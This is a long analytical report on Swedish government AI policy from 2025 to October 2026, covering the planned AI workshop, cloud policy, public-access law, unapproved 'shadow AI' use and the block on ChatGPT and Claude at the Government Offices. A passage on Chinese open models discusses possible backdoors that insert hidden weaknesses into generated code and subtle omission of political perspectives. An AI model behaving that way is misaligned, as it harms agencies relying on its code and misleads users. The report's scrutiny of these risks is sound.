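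Sand did not address the points about data, bias or democracy, and spent most of the article complaining that the government was too slow. More than two years had passed since Kristersson announced an AI commission, and the national AI strategy was due only a little over six months before the 2026 election, too late for the government to do much with it. Sand also worried about a planned "AI workshop", a shared AI resource for public bodies that the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency were investigating with 30 million kronor. Sand argued that many authorities would do little while they waited for the strategy and the workshop.

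TechSverige's members sell AI services to the public sector, so they would benefit if authorities bought from companies instead of building much themselves, as Sand wanted. The warning about waiting still deserves some weight, because officials whose employer is waiting for a strategy have no approved tool and can easily use a free chatbot instead.

### December 2025: a stopped model and the question of origin

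In December 2025, news spread that a Swedish agency had stopped using an AI language model, and many headlines focused on the model's country of origin. Christoffer Juhlin, a project manager at Sweden's state research institute, RISE, argued in an article that this was the wrong issue. RISE had been in the reference group for the national guidelines. Juhlin named neither the agency nor the model, and their identities remain unclear. Readers can still assess Juhlin's general argument, but not whether this agency was right to stop.

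Juhlin starts from the difference between a model and a service. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to calculate an answer. A developer can sell access to the model over the internet as a service, or publish the file so that anyone with powerful enough computers can run a copy. DeepSeek has done both. An official who uses DeepSeek's website sends text to the company. If the official's agency has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own servers, the text stays within the agency.

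An organisation that uses a cloud service therefore needs legal agreements and technical protection. Juhlin argues that if the organisation runs the model itself and sends nothing out, the model is not automatically more dangerous because of where it was developed, and needs the same care as any other. When people confuse the two cases, public bodies stop technically reasonable projects.

The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, had made nearly the same distinction between DeepSeek's services and its models in July 2025. It warned against using DeepSeek's products, applications, websites and programming interfaces on devices connected to critical and other important information systems (NÚKIB, 2025). According to *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* (2025), a Charles University notice to its users, the warning did not cover the company's open-source language models.

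According to RISE, an organisation that runs a model locally has to manage access rights, logging, updates, wrong answers and the model's possible access to internal systems itself. A large agency with its own data centre may handle this well, but a small one might be safer with a good contract with a supplier, since a badly maintained server is also a security risk. Swedish authorities also cannot run Claude on their own machines without Anthropic's cooperation, because the company does not publish the model's weights.

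The harder objection is that a model may retain risks from its origin wherever it runs. In a blog post, *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, the programmer Simon Willison cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that many companies refuse to use Chinese models even on their own premises, and even when their staff understand that the weights alone cannot send anything back to the developer. Willison traces the problem to the undisclosed training data. Without it, nobody can rule out that a model would put hidden weaknesses, known as backdoors, into code it writes, or spread Chinese values in subtler ways.

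The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence operations, has taken an interest in this second possibility. Its report *Guided Intelligence* discusses the spread of Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi during 2025, and notes that researchers have only begun to study how chatbots affect people's views and decisions, for instance when they vote.

Juhlin accepts much of this and says that some models avoid or tone down politically sensitive subjects and controversial historical events, often so subtly that users notice only over time that perspectives are missing. Juhlin adds that training data and later adjustments shape every model, whether Chinese, American or European, and that an organisation running its own copy can better test it and limit what staff use it for.

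An agency can test for omissions by asking a model a few hundred questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, but a backdoor that activates only in rare circumstances is much harder to find. An agency that lets a model write code for its own systems therefore has good reason to care who trained it. When a model summarizes a Swedish draft memo, where the text is sent matters far more than the model's answers about Chinese history. Juhlin is right about the most common office tasks, but origin deserves more weight for code and for the sort of open political question that Kristersson was asking.

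## January to September 2026: pressure to use more AI and the legal questions left open

In the nine months before the block, the Swedish government kept telling public bodies to use more AI. It wanted Sweden to be the best country in the world at using AI in public administration. Its main answer to officials' need for a safe place to use AI was a shared "AI workshop" (AI-verkstad), which was still mostly a plan at the start of 2026.

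### The AI workshop

The idea for the AI workshop came from the AI Commission, which the government appointed in late 2023. In February 2025 it proposed a common infrastructure for developing and delivering AI services in the public sector. The government then asked the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) and the Tax Agency (Skatteverket) to work out what the workshop should contain, who should run it and how to pay for it. They submitted their study, *Svar på regeringsuppdraget att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad*, to the Ministry of Finance on 12 January 2026.

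The two agencies interviewed people at five state agencies, four regions and five municipalities, and read reports that 25 state agencies had written about their own use of AI. Most public bodies were interested in AI but had made little progress in using it. State agencies wanted secure services that suited Swedish conditions and did not depend on global companies or countries outside the EU. The study also cites the government's Productivity Commission, which thought uncertainty about how staff may use AI was probably a particular obstacle in workplaces.

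The agencies proposed that the workshop should offer:

- support and advice, for instance on law and procurement, with a web portal as the way in;
- a catalogue of quality-checked AI services that a public body can use without developing anything itself;
- a technical platform where public bodies can experiment, develop their own services and eventually run them in daily work.

They tested a small part of this with the municipality of Mörbylånga, which got access to a Social Insurance Agency service that masks personal data. Such a tool could remove names from a text before an official gives it to a chatbot, but it would probably not detect that page five of the invented EU memo is secret.

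The workshop's role would depend on how much control a public body needs over its data and technology. A body that needs little control would normally buy from private companies, and the workshop would only help it choose. For a body that needs a lot, the workshop would provide its own technology in a publicly owned cloud and keep each organisation's data separate. This partly answers TechSverige's complaint that the state was building too much itself. The workshop was therefore never meant to replace ChatGPT for every office task. A public body could still use a commercial service for harmless text, while a confidential negotiating paper might justify using the publicly owned cloud.

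Each agency would run its own part of the workshop. The two would jointly decide selected strategic questions, and users would have a single point of entry. The agencies argued that dividing the systems and skills between them would make the workshop less vulnerable to disruption.

They planned for the workshop to offer one to five services in 2026, to at most ten organisations. Another 20 to 40 organisations could join in 2027 and 40 to 50 more in 2028, for a total of about 100 at most. Sweden has more than 200 state agencies, 290 municipalities and 21 regions. The platform would not run services developed by its users until 2028, and then only in a pilot for up to five organisations. Even if everything went to plan, very few officials would have had any service from the workshop by October 2026.

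The agencies estimated the cost at about 1.46 billion kronor over five years. They expected to need the equivalent of 110 to 160 full-time staff, who would make up nearly three-quarters of that cost. The government had announced 200 million kronor a year, half to each agency.

| Year | Estimated cost (million kronor) | Announced funding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 184 | 200 | +16 |
| 2027 | 262 | 200 | −62 |
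| 2028 | 345 | 200 | −145 |
| 2029 | 347 | 200 | −147 |
| 2030 | 325 | 200 | −125 |

The workshop could charge fees, but the agencies doubted that fees would cover the gap within a year or two. They warned that without stable funding the workshop could take resources from their other work. Neither agency can spend the other's half of the money, and changing the split would probably require a government proposal to parliament.

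Fees also create legal problems. Municipalities and regions would probably have to put a paid service out to tender, while a free one might count as state aid under EU law. Serving state agencies is easier. The agencies thought that services with high security requirements were probably compatible with the rules on state aid and competition, but they were less sure about simpler services and advised against offering them until the government had taken steps to clarify the legal position.

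Försäkringskassan and Skatteverket asked for a commission to draft legislation, including a rule that would make it easier for public bodies to share secret data within the workshop. They thought the law was probably the largest uncertainty in their timetable. In a footnote, they added that the legal position on cloud services from non-EU countries was unclear and that each public body would have to make its own assessment.

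### The strategy and the action plan

In February 2026 the government adopted its AI strategy, which aimed to make Sweden one of the world's ten leading AI nations. On 19 February it instructed Digg and the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) to support the strategy and report jointly every February from 2027 to 2030, according to Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Post- och telestyrelsen* (2026).

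The government's action plan, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, set out the practical measures. Just over 100 agencies, county administrative boards and universities had received assignments or reporting requirements on data and AI. The government wanted them to get better at using both to develop their work and improve its quality. Universities were to report on how they were adapting their courses.

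Most of the plan covers measures the government had taken or intended to take, and it had decided most of them in 2025. For the public sector, the plan listed the guidelines on generative AI, a coming cloud policy and the AI workshop, which the government had now told the two agencies to set up. The government had also increased funding for IMY's "regulatory sandbox", in which public bodies can test an idea in dialogue with the data protection authority before they start using it. This part of the plan set no target for how many officials should use AI and recommended no particular tool.

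The reporting requirements still put some pressure on agencies, because agency heads who had to tell the government how their agencies could use more AI had a reason to approve new tools. They were also responsible for information security, and few approved tools were ready. It must have been tempting to let staff experiment and sort out the agreements later.

On 21 May the government appointed a national coordinator to speed up work on language models that reflect Swedish culture, society and law (Regeringen, *En nationell samordnare för svenska språkmodeller*, 2026). IMY had already chosen AI in the public sector as one of its priorities for the year (MLex, *Swedish privacy watchdog to focus on AI, child protection, law enforcement*).

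The cloud policy came on 28 May. The AI Commission had wanted the government to clarify when public bodies could use cloud services from companies outside the EU. The policy still allowed such services, but left each public body to assess them and take responsibility for its choice. Finansdepartementet described digital sovereignty as a matter of degree, with stricter requirements where the risks are greatest. Public bodies should keep a high degree of control over very sensitive information, and their contracts should let them move data to another supplier or take over the work themselves. The ministry pointed out that a European supplier is not automatically safe, since other European countries may have laws that give their authorities access to data.

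This advice is sensible, but it does not tell an agency whether a particular service is acceptable. In an assignment issued the same day, 28 May 2026, the government told PTS to give public bodies guidance on weighing efficiency against security. Guidelines on security requirements in IT procurement were not due until 11 December, more than six weeks after the Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude.

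### Malin Östh's question

Malin Östh, a Left Party member of parliament, had already asked in question 2025/26:522 how the government would ensure that agencies instructed to use more AI had the skills and conditions to do so lawfully and efficiently. Östh noted that several of these agencies handle very sensitive data.

Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, replied on 25 February, the week after the government adopted the strategy. In Finansdepartementet's *Förutsättningar för ökad AI-användning inom offentlig sektor* (2026), he wrote that not using AI and new technology also carried risks. If Sweden fell behind, he argued, other countries and actors could determine how AI developed and which values shaped it.

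Slottner then listed the support available to agencies. The AI workshop would offer secure infrastructure and expertise, including on legal and ethical questions. IMY's sandbox would help agencies with data protection and share the lessons with others. Digg and IMY had published their guidelines. Slottner ended by saying he had great confidence in the agencies.

In the reply, Slottner warned of a risk to Sweden's influence over AI, which has little to do with whether a case officer at an agency knows what not to type into a chatbot. Avoiding AI has other drawbacks that Slottner did not mention. An agency may keep applicants waiting longer than necessary, and officials without an approved tool may find an unapproved one.

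The answer on skills also had little substance. Six weeks earlier, Slottner's ministry had received the two agencies' study, which cited a survey by the trade union Akavia. Only seven of Sweden's 30 largest state agencies told Akavia they had offered staff training in how AI can be used. The study also cited a 2024 Digg survey that found agencies generally poor at managing their data. The workshop might eventually help with both problems, but Östh was asking about agencies that already had their instructions.

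### Anne Kaun's critique

The media researcher Anne Kaun raises an objection that training would not remove. In her 2026 essay *AI – den bättre byråkraten?* ("AI, the better bureaucrat?"), she argues that generative AI fits badly with how a bureaucracy is supposed to work.

The dream of automating public administration is old. Kaun describes a German cartoon, reprinted in a Swedish trade union magazine in 1956, in which a giant machine handles tax, lost property and weddings while two engineers hold up a portrait of the extinct civil servant. The appeal is understandable, because bureaucrats are supposed to apply the same rules to everybody, and a computer can follow a rule without fatigue or favouritism. The municipality of Trelleborg, for example, has automated parts of its work on social assistance. Simple systems like this follow fixed instructions and do not learn.

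Generative AI language models predict which words are likely to come next rather than applying rules that an official could look up. Kaun borrows the media scholar Simone Natale's phrase "logic of deception" to describe how the machine seems intelligent because its users believe that it is.

An authority must be able to explain its decisions. If an official rejects an application because an income is above a limit, the applicant can check the limit and appeal. A model that recommends rejection can also produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

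Kaun's most serious example is from the Netherlands, where the state used an automated system to look for benefit fraud. Between 2012 and 2019, the state refused benefits to about 30,000 people and made some repay past benefits. The system's risk indicators included dual nationality and a "foreign-sounding name". Some families reportedly lost custody of their children.

The Dutch system scored people for risk and was not a chatbot, so the case is more relevant to systems that automatically flag people as suspicious than to generative AI. An official who asks for a half-page summary of a memo is not deciding anybody's benefits. Kaun's distinction between rules and predictions matters most when officials use a model to judge individual cases, and less when they use it for drafts that somebody will read and correct. But a minister who reads only the summary depends on the model to select the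 important points, and it could omit one. The same objection applies to Copilot, whatever the agreement with the supplier.

### FRA and the new AI models

In the summer, the government turned to the risks that new AI models could pose to cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help both the people who maintain the software and anyone who wants to break into it.

On 1 July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre took over cyber work from the Agency for Civil Defence, including CERT-SE, the national team that handles IT incidents (CERT-SE, *Nu samlas cyberverksamheten hos Nationellt cybersäkerhetscenter*, 2026). The centre is part of FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency.

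Eight days later, the government announced that the centre would coordinate and strengthen cybersecurity work linked to the development of new AI models (Regeringen, press release, 9 July 2026). The assignment, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), made FRA responsible for this coordination at national level. On 4 September the government also asked FRA and the Armed Forces to analyse and begin developing a national cybersecurity capability that uses AI (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten*, 2026).

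An official who pastes a memo into a public chatbot creates a different problem, because the text reaches the provider without a break-in. If the provider keeps the memo in a chat history, an attacker who gets into the provider's systems can read it without breaching the Government Offices. The FRA assignments show that the government was paying more attention to AI as a security problem by the summer, but there is no public evidence that they led to the block.

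### Directive 2026:116

On 3 September 2026, less than eight weeks before the block, the government appointed an inquiry into how AI and external cloud services fit with the principle of public access. Its instructions are in directive 2026:116, Regeringen's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026). The investigator must report by 15 November 2027 and answer four questions:

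- How do authorities use AI, including AI tools in external cloud services?
- To what extent are the records that these tools generate or store official documents?
- How does the use of such tools affect the public's access to official documents?
- How is this use likely to develop, especially in relation to public access?

The government had long urged agencies to use more AI, yet it still had to ask the first question. The official statistics it cited, which predate ChatGPT, showed that nearly 23 per cent of public-sector units used AI in 2019 and nearly 27 per cent in 2021.

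The second question is the hardest legally. An official might send the unfinished EU memo to a contracted service and receive a summary. The draft is not yet an official document, but a text that arrives at an authority from outside normally is. The Freedom of the Press Act makes an exception when an outside party has only done technical processing or storage of the authority's own document. If writing a summary counts as technical processing, the summary is still a working paper. Otherwise, it may become an official document as soon as the official receives it.

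Anyone could then ask for it, though the Government Offices could still withhold the secret parts.

The same phrase, "technical processing", appears in section 2 a of the Secrecy Act, the exception that lets authorities give secret information to IT suppliers. According to the Swedish government, it has the same meaning in both laws. A narrow interpretation would therefore turn more AI answers into official documents and reduce what authorities may send to a supplier. A broad interpretation would make contracted AI services easier to use in both respects, but the public would have access to fewer documents.

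The courts have given only limited help. In 2024 the Supreme Administrative Court considered a document that staff at the National Audit Office had worked on together in an external cloud service. It found that transferring the document to the service did not make it official. But the staff had written that text themselves, while a model generates new text. The government acknowledged in the directive that no guiding rulings existed on authorities' use of AI and public access, and that the uncertainty could hold back the technology.

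In the directive, the government described section 2 a without questioning its requirement that the supplier work on the authority's behalf, so pasting secrets into a public chatbot remained unlawful. The open questions mainly concern services with an agreement, such as Copilot: how much a supplier's model may do with secret text, and who may later ask to read the result.

Authorities will have to work without answers for some time. The government asked the investigator to describe and analyse the law, including whether it makes AI unnecessarily difficult to use, but not to draft amendments. Any change based on the findings would probably need further preparation after November 2027. Parliament would normally have to approve any change to the Freedom of the Press Act twice, with an election in between.

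On the same day, the government appointed a separate inquiry into whether to abolish secrecy between authorities where it protects individuals' personal and financial circumstances. The inquiry will also consider whether authorities should be able to share secret information with private parties in some situations, according to Regeringen's *Avskaffad sekretess mellan myndigheter och förbättrade möjligheter till informationsutbyte* (2026). The main proposal could make it easier for authorities such as the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency to combine their data. It would not affect the secrecy of the EU memo, which protects Sweden's negotiating position rather than an individual.

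## 2023 to 2026: unapproved use in public bodies and what earlier blocks achieved

Before the government asked in September 2026 how authorities use AI, the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket) had already carried out an internal review. The agency, which is responsible for the state's roads and railways, found that employees had entered sensitive information in ten AI tools. Dolejš's *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*, a Czech trade press article about the Government Offices' block, mentions the finding. Закон і Бізнес's *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Euronews' report, dates the review to the beginning of 2026.

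### Ten tools at the Transport Administration

Both articles describe the review second-hand, in only a sentence or two. The number of tools doesn't show how common the problem was, because one employee could have tried all ten or hundreds could have used each of them. Neither article names the tools, says how many staff used them or defines "sensitive", which at a transport agency could mean anything from a complainant's phone number to the weak points of a railway bridge.

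The reviewers' method is also unknown. Ordinary network records do not include what people type, so the agency may have inspected decrypted traffic, searched work accounts or asked employees. Traffic inspection misses private phones, and employees have good reason to say little to their employer about something that could be a crime. The agency had no way to find out whether anyone at the AI companies read the information.

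According to Закон і Бізнес, Mikael Wettercrantz said the Government Offices decided on their block after this review. TT's report does not mention the review, and Dolejš cites it only as another example of the risk. The Government Offices may well have known about the review, but one line in a rewrite of another outlet's article is weak evidence that it caused the block.

The finding is still a reason to act. It came about a year after the national guidelines advised employers to decide in advance which tools staff could use. But it is a weaker argument for blocking two named services, because even if ChatGPT and Claude were both among the ten tools, blocking them would have left the other eight open.

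### Google Translate at the Social Insurance Agency

Two employees at the Social Insurance Agency translated documents with Google Translate without first removing sensitive personal data, and the text ended up on Google's servers. Green (2026) reported in *Använde Google Translate på jobbet* that the agency's disciplinary board, which includes union representatives, decided on 27 August 2026 to refer both employees to prosecutors.

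The agency said nobody suspected the employees of intending to break their duty of confidentiality. Leaking secret information carries up to four years in prison, according to Green, but the board members seemed to agree that this was negligence, for which the penalty is a fine. The board has paused its decision on whether to discipline the two during the legal process, which could take six months to a year.

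Both employees said they had been under heavy pressure to work faster and save money. Thomas Åding, who chairs the union ST at the agency and sits on the board, agreed that they had used the tool wrongly. He argued that the board should treat it as a mistake, and that such mistakes can happen when an employer stresses speed so much. The union did not formally object to the referral.

The agency has its own service for masking personal data, which it tested with Mörbylånga. It is unclear whether the two employees could have used that service, or whether they had an approved translation tool.

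A block on ChatGPT and Claude would not have stopped them. Many people have used Google Translate for years and probably do not think of it as AI, let alone think of using it as disclosing a file to a company. The case therefore supports training and a good approved translator at least as much as it supports a longer blocklist.

### What the surveys count

It is hard to say how many Swedish officials use AI tools their employer has not approved, because the best recent Swedish figures measure AI use of every kind. Akavia's *Från potential till praktik* (2026) is based on a May 2025 survey of the union's members, who are graduates such as economists, lawyers, social scientists and communications staff. The survey had 3,845 respondents, a response rate of 37 per cent.

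Among members working for the state, 26 per cent used AI at work every day or every week, compared with 45 per cent in municipalities and 61 per cent in the private sector. The share of regular users among all members rose from 13 per cent in 2023 to 29 per cent in 2024 and 49 per cent in 2025.

The professions that Akavia organises are common in the ministries. If the same 26 per cent of the 4,848 people at the Government Offices were regular users in the spring of 2025, that would be about 1,260 people, and probably many more by the time of the block. But that number would include people using Copilot or another approved tool as their employer wanted.

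Akavia warns about unapproved use, often called shadow AI. Only 2 per cent of its members said that AI permeated their whole organisation, while 37 per cent said that mainly a few individuals used it. These figures suggest that unapproved use starts when people find their own tools before their employers have organised anything.

In a survey covering all sectors, the Finnish IT company Solita found that 53 per cent of respondents in Sweden used generative AI at work, against 65 per cent in Denmark and 62 per cent in Finland. Denmark also had the highest share complying with guidelines, at 71 per cent. Solita concludes that clear guidelines increase use, because people are more willing to experiment when they know what is allowed. This is plausible, but data from three countries is not enough to prove it. Danish employers may have written more guidelines because their staff were already using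 more AI. Solita also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells digital services to organisations considering AI projects.

Surveys abroad have covered unapproved use more directly. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, cites a Thomson Reuters report in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved, compared with 34 per cent of professionals in all industries. Butler does not give the number of respondents. Startup Daily's *A new study reveals around a quarter of workers*, an article on an Australian government report, gives a similar range of 21 to 27 per cent. However, that range comes from several studies of workers in general and refers to people who use AI without their manager knowing.

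In 2025 a New Zealand union, the Public Service Association, surveyed 900 members about their use of AI. NZ Herald reported that 94 per cent described their use as self-initiated. Like using AI without telling a manager, this is not quite the same as using a forbidden tool, since an official who opens an approved assistant without being told to would fit the description. More worryingly, 58 per cent had not been told what information they must not upload to public platforms such as ChatGPT, and only 12 per cent of those using AI had received training in using it at work.

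Boucher, Tangi and colleagues surveyed public sector managers in seven EU countries for *GenAI in the shadows*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. A substantial minority used generative AI in their own work or planned to, often for writing. Much of this was on their own initiative, without an organisational policy. A ban may therefore affect some of the managers who are supposed to enforce it.

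A fair guess is that about a quarter of public employees use AI tools without approval in the countries that have figures, but definitions vary too much for this estimate to be reliable. There is no comparable figure for Swedish ministries. None of these percentages measures how often employees entered secret information rather than using the tools for something harmless, such as finding a synonym.

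### The Swedish authorities that had already acted

Dolejš writes that the blocks Ekot found at the Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care (SiS) both cover ChatGPT and Claude. TT reports the blocks but doesn't name the services. Both authorities had introduced their blocks by 23 October 2026, when TT published its report, but neither TT nor Dolejš says when.

It makes sense that these two were early. Swedish tax authorities hold information about people's finances that is secret almost regardless of whether disclosing it would do harm. SiS has files on the health, addictions and family lives of young people in compulsory care. A case officer there has far less harmless text to paste into a chatbot than an official at the Ministry of Finance.

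Neither TT nor Dolejš says what staff at the two authorities can use instead. They may now have Microsoft Copilot, as staff at the Government Offices do, but the Tax Agency had been cautious about Microsoft, and Copilot was not a ready-made substitute there in early 2024. In November 2023 the agency decided to investigate whether it could adopt Microsoft 365, the company's package of online office programs, and Teams, its meeting and chat service. Skatteverket (2024), a memo from the agency's IT department, dates from February 2024, when that work was still going on, and includes a section on unlawful disclosure to American authorities.

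The shared AI workshop was unlikely to provide a replacement in time, but the Tax Agency has the technical staff to build its own tool. Any assessment of the SiS block depends heavily on whether SiS has an approved chatbot, because without one, staff have to give up a convenience that many of them use at home.

In October, the Enforcement Authority was preparing the question of whether to introduce a block, according to TT. At a Swedish authority, this normally means that officials are gathering material for a decision, so it could still have decided not to.

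A public body can also decide that a contracted service is too risky. The City of Gothenburg, Göteborgs Stad, temporarily closed Copilot for its employees while it investigated how to make such services safer. The city had data protection terms with Microsoft but still saw a risk that staff would enter sensitive information, which an agreement cannot control. The Government Offices started from much the same problem but directed staff to Copilot.

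### Britain's Department for Work and Pensions

Foreign authorities introduced restrictions earlier, and some have since lifted them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) handles welfare and pension payments for about 20 million people. By February 2024 it had changed its rules so that staff "must not attempt to access public AI applications (such as ChatGPT)", Fortune (2024) reported. The rule applied to both department business and department-approved devices.

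The first part of that rule covers more than a web filter can. A DWP official who summarised a benefits file on a private phone at home would have broken it, even though the department's equipment could not have detected this. A block on work computers removes the easy route, but officials can't tell from the block alone whether they may use their phones instead. In Sweden the Secrecy Act partly fills that gap because it applies to officials wherever they disclose information, but it covers only secret information.

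In December 2023 the DWP described its approach to employees' use of generative AI as "test and learn". It barred the public tools while it tried out others, and in May 2025 it lifted the ban on ChatGPT but kept the one on DeepSeek.

The ban had lasted about fifteen months. The department may have ended it because it had failed, or may have found it useful until it had better rules and trained staff. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many officials used ChatGPT before the ban, how many continued during it, and what they typed. Either way, the reversal shows that a large department with very sensitive files eventually thought it could manage ChatGPT without a general ban.

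The DWP began with a rule against all public AI applications and later narrowed it to DeepSeek. Sweden's Government Offices did the opposite, first blocking only DeepSeek and then extending the block to ChatGPT and Claude.

### Congress changes its mind about Copilot

In June 2023 the US House of Representatives restricted its staff to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot. Staff could use it for research and evaluation but were not to build it into their daily work. They had to keep the privacy settings on and could paste in only text that was already public.

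In March 2024 the House barred the commercial version of Copilot from its computers because its cybersecurity office thought the assistant could leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. The House intended to assess a version that Microsoft was preparing for government customers. For a while, House staff could use ChatGPT within limits but not Copilot, almost the reverse of the arrangement in the Swedish ministries two and a half years later.

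In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would begin giving its staff Copilot, which had been barred for about eighteen months. The Senate makes its own rules and has approved ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's Gemini, according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*. The House's full list of permitted tools in late 2026 is less clear.

That article is mainly about a different sort of block. The State Department replaced Claude with ChatGPT because President Trump had ordered an immediate stop to its use, after Anthropic refused to let the government use the model for purposes including mass domestic surveillance. The dispute was about permitted uses, so the order is no evidence that Claude protects confidential information less well. A list of government chatbot "bans" can therefore mix very different problems.

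The House's experience with Copilot is more useful for Sweden because the House restricted a particular version under particular terms, then lifted the restriction once a version it could accept was available. The Government Offices could likewise lift their block by signing an agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic if the lack of one is their real objection, but the offer of an agreement would not change much if they think two more suppliers would be too many to supervise.

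### Do blocks drive staff to their phones?

The most common objection to blocks is that people get around them. Butler writes that outright bans tend to make unapproved use harder to see rather than end it. This is plausible, but Butler gives no data on what happened after a ban. The 27 per cent figure is the share of people using unapproved tools at a single point in time, and it includes people whose employers had banned nothing.

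Butler's practical advice is also more favourable to blocks than the slogan is. It includes network controls and lists of permitted applications, as long as staff have access to approved tools that meet their needs.

Some survey answers support that condition. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* describes a survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States that the security company BlackFog commissioned in November 2025. Digiworld's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* reports that 63 per cent of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI tools without the IT department's oversight if the company had approved no alternative. Sixty per cent would accept security risks to work more efficiently or meet a deadline. BlackFog sells protection against data leaks and benefits from alarming answers. The respondents came from all sectors, and they were describing what they found acceptable,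 not what they had done after a block.

Providing an approved tool, as the Government Offices do, does not necessarily end unapproved use. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* cites an EY survey in which 72 per cent of American federal respondents, and 59 per cent in state and local government, said their agency had made an AI tool available. Forrester maintains that unapproved use continues anyway. One reason could be that the approved tool is worse at the task. Another is embarrassment. The Australian report found that people hid their use because it felt like cheating or because they feared looking lazy, and a work account that logs their use is little help to people who want to hide it from their employer.

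Swedish research on this has only started. *AI i skuggorna* (Bergh, Hörnfeldt and Schnitzer, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Lund University, examines how organisations in Sweden that use Copilot try to manage the risks of unapproved AI. The study is qualitative, which suits it to describing the measures organisations take, but it cannot establish how much use moved to private devices.

An employer's own records are a poor guide to what a block achieved. Suppose that 1,000 people at an authority used a public chatbot in the week before a block. After it, 800 might switch to the approved assistant, 150 might stop and 50 might move to their phones. Alternatively, 300 might switch, 200 might stop and 500 might move to their phones. In both cases, the network records would show the number of people visiting the blocked sites falling from 1,000 to zero, and management could report a complete success.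 The only sign of the difference would be in the figures for the approved assistant, which would also rise if people who had never used a chatbot began to try it.

The risk also depends on what each person shares from a phone. An official who can quickly paste forty pages into a chatbot on a work computer may ask only a general question on a phone. Five hundred people doing that could expose less text than the original thousand did. But the text could be more sensitive if the people who switch to phones are those with the most urgent work. Nobody has published figures that would show which outcome is more likely at a Swedish authority.

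Evidence of what a block achieves would not be very hard to collect. An authority could ask its staff anonymously, a month before a block and again a few months after, which tools they had used for work in the past week and on whose device. In October 2026 Sweden could also have made a rough comparison between the Tax Agency, which had a block, and the Enforcement Authority, which did not yet have one. Both handle large numbers of files about people's money. Their staff and tools differ, so the result would have been imprecise, but it would have given the Enforcement Authority a better basis for its decision than foreign vendor surveys.

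## 23 to 26 October 2026: the decision, its reasons and its reach

The block became public on Friday 23 October 2026, when the radio news programme Ekot reported that staff at the Government Offices would lose access to ChatGPT and Claude on their work computers from Monday 26 October. TT summarised the story the same day, and Dagens PS had it online just before 3 p.m.

TT's headline used the word *uppges*, which Swedish journalists use for claims they have not confirmed. Ekot had seen what TT called, in quotation marks, "internal information". The Government Offices do not appear to have issued a press release, then or later, so nearly everything the public knows about the decision comes from Ekot, a report by the public broadcaster SVT and one message on the staff intranet.

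### From the decision to the Monday start

It is unclear who made the decision or when. Jørgenrud attributes it to the Government Offices and names no official. Digitalisation director Mikael Wettercrantz explained it to the staff. Someone in his post could well have the power to block a website on work computers, but the decision may also have come from higher up.

The Government Offices had decided on the block by Friday at the latest, and probably much earlier. According to PCWPlus.hu, they had already reviewed Copilot and tightened its settings. The Swedish company Intric (2026) had announced on 8 July that it had won the contract to supply them with an AI platform. They may have waited until October, rather than imposing the block in the spring, so that they could arrange a replacement for staff first, but this is a guess from the order of events.

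Ekot may have got its internal information from the intranet message, which thousands of people could presumably read, so it did not necessarily need a well-placed source. Swedish law also gives public employees wide freedom to tell journalists about their work and generally forbids their employers to investigate who did so.

The block took effect on Monday 26 October. Dolejš wrote that day that staff could no longer open the two services "from today", and Euronews also reported that the ban was in force. Neither quotes an official who was blocked from opening ChatGPT. But the date is probably correct, because no outlet has reported a delay and Jørgenrud described the block as in place on 6 November.

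The gap between Friday and Monday suggests that the Government Offices were carrying out a plan rather than responding to an emergency. If managers had just discovered that someone was pasting negotiating positions into ChatGPT, they would probably not have left it open over the weekend. This is weak evidence, since IT departments often avoid making changes on Fridays and little office work is done on Saturdays.

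Advance notice also gave staff some time to retrieve old conversations. Officials who had used a chatbot for work might have drafts and summaries stored in accounts they could no longer open on their work computers after Monday, though they could presumably still log in from a private computer. Some of these texts could be official documents, which lawyers at the county administrative boards had warned staff not to delete without permission. No outlet reports whether the Government Offices told staff what to do with their chats.

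### What Wettercrantz wrote

TT quotes only a few words of the intranet message, "konsekvenser för vår informationssäkerhet" ("consequences for our information security"). In TT's paraphrase of the rest of the sentence, using AI services without an agreement *can* have these consequences. In the words TT reported, Wettercrantz does not mention an incident, a law or a foreign country, and does not accuse OpenAI or Anthropic of wrongdoing.

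TT also reports, without attributing this to Wettercrantz, that the block is meant to make staff use the services the Government Offices have approved. An employer might want everyone on the same few tools even if all chatbots were equally safe, because it is easier to train people, check logs and answer questions about two services than about twenty. Dolejš and Jørgenrud both emphasise this second reason, while Il Post gives more attention to the missing agreements.

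Il Post adds that, according to the government, some employees had been using AI services without any agreement to protect the information they shared. TT's summary does not include this. The claim is unsurprising, since there would be little reason to block services that nobody used, and Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson had said a year earlier that colleagues used AI every day. Il Post does not say how many employees were involved or what they had typed.

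Wettercrantz's short sentence changed as news outlets repeated it. The version on the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, which relied on TechRadar, differs most from the Swedish original.

| Outlet | Date | Wettercrantz's point, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Dagens PS (TT) | 23 October | Using AI services without an agreement can have "consequences for our information security" |
| Dolejš | 26 October | Using unapproved AI services can have "consequences for our information security" |
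| PCWPlus.hu | 26 October | Uncontrolled use of AI can pose serious information security risks |
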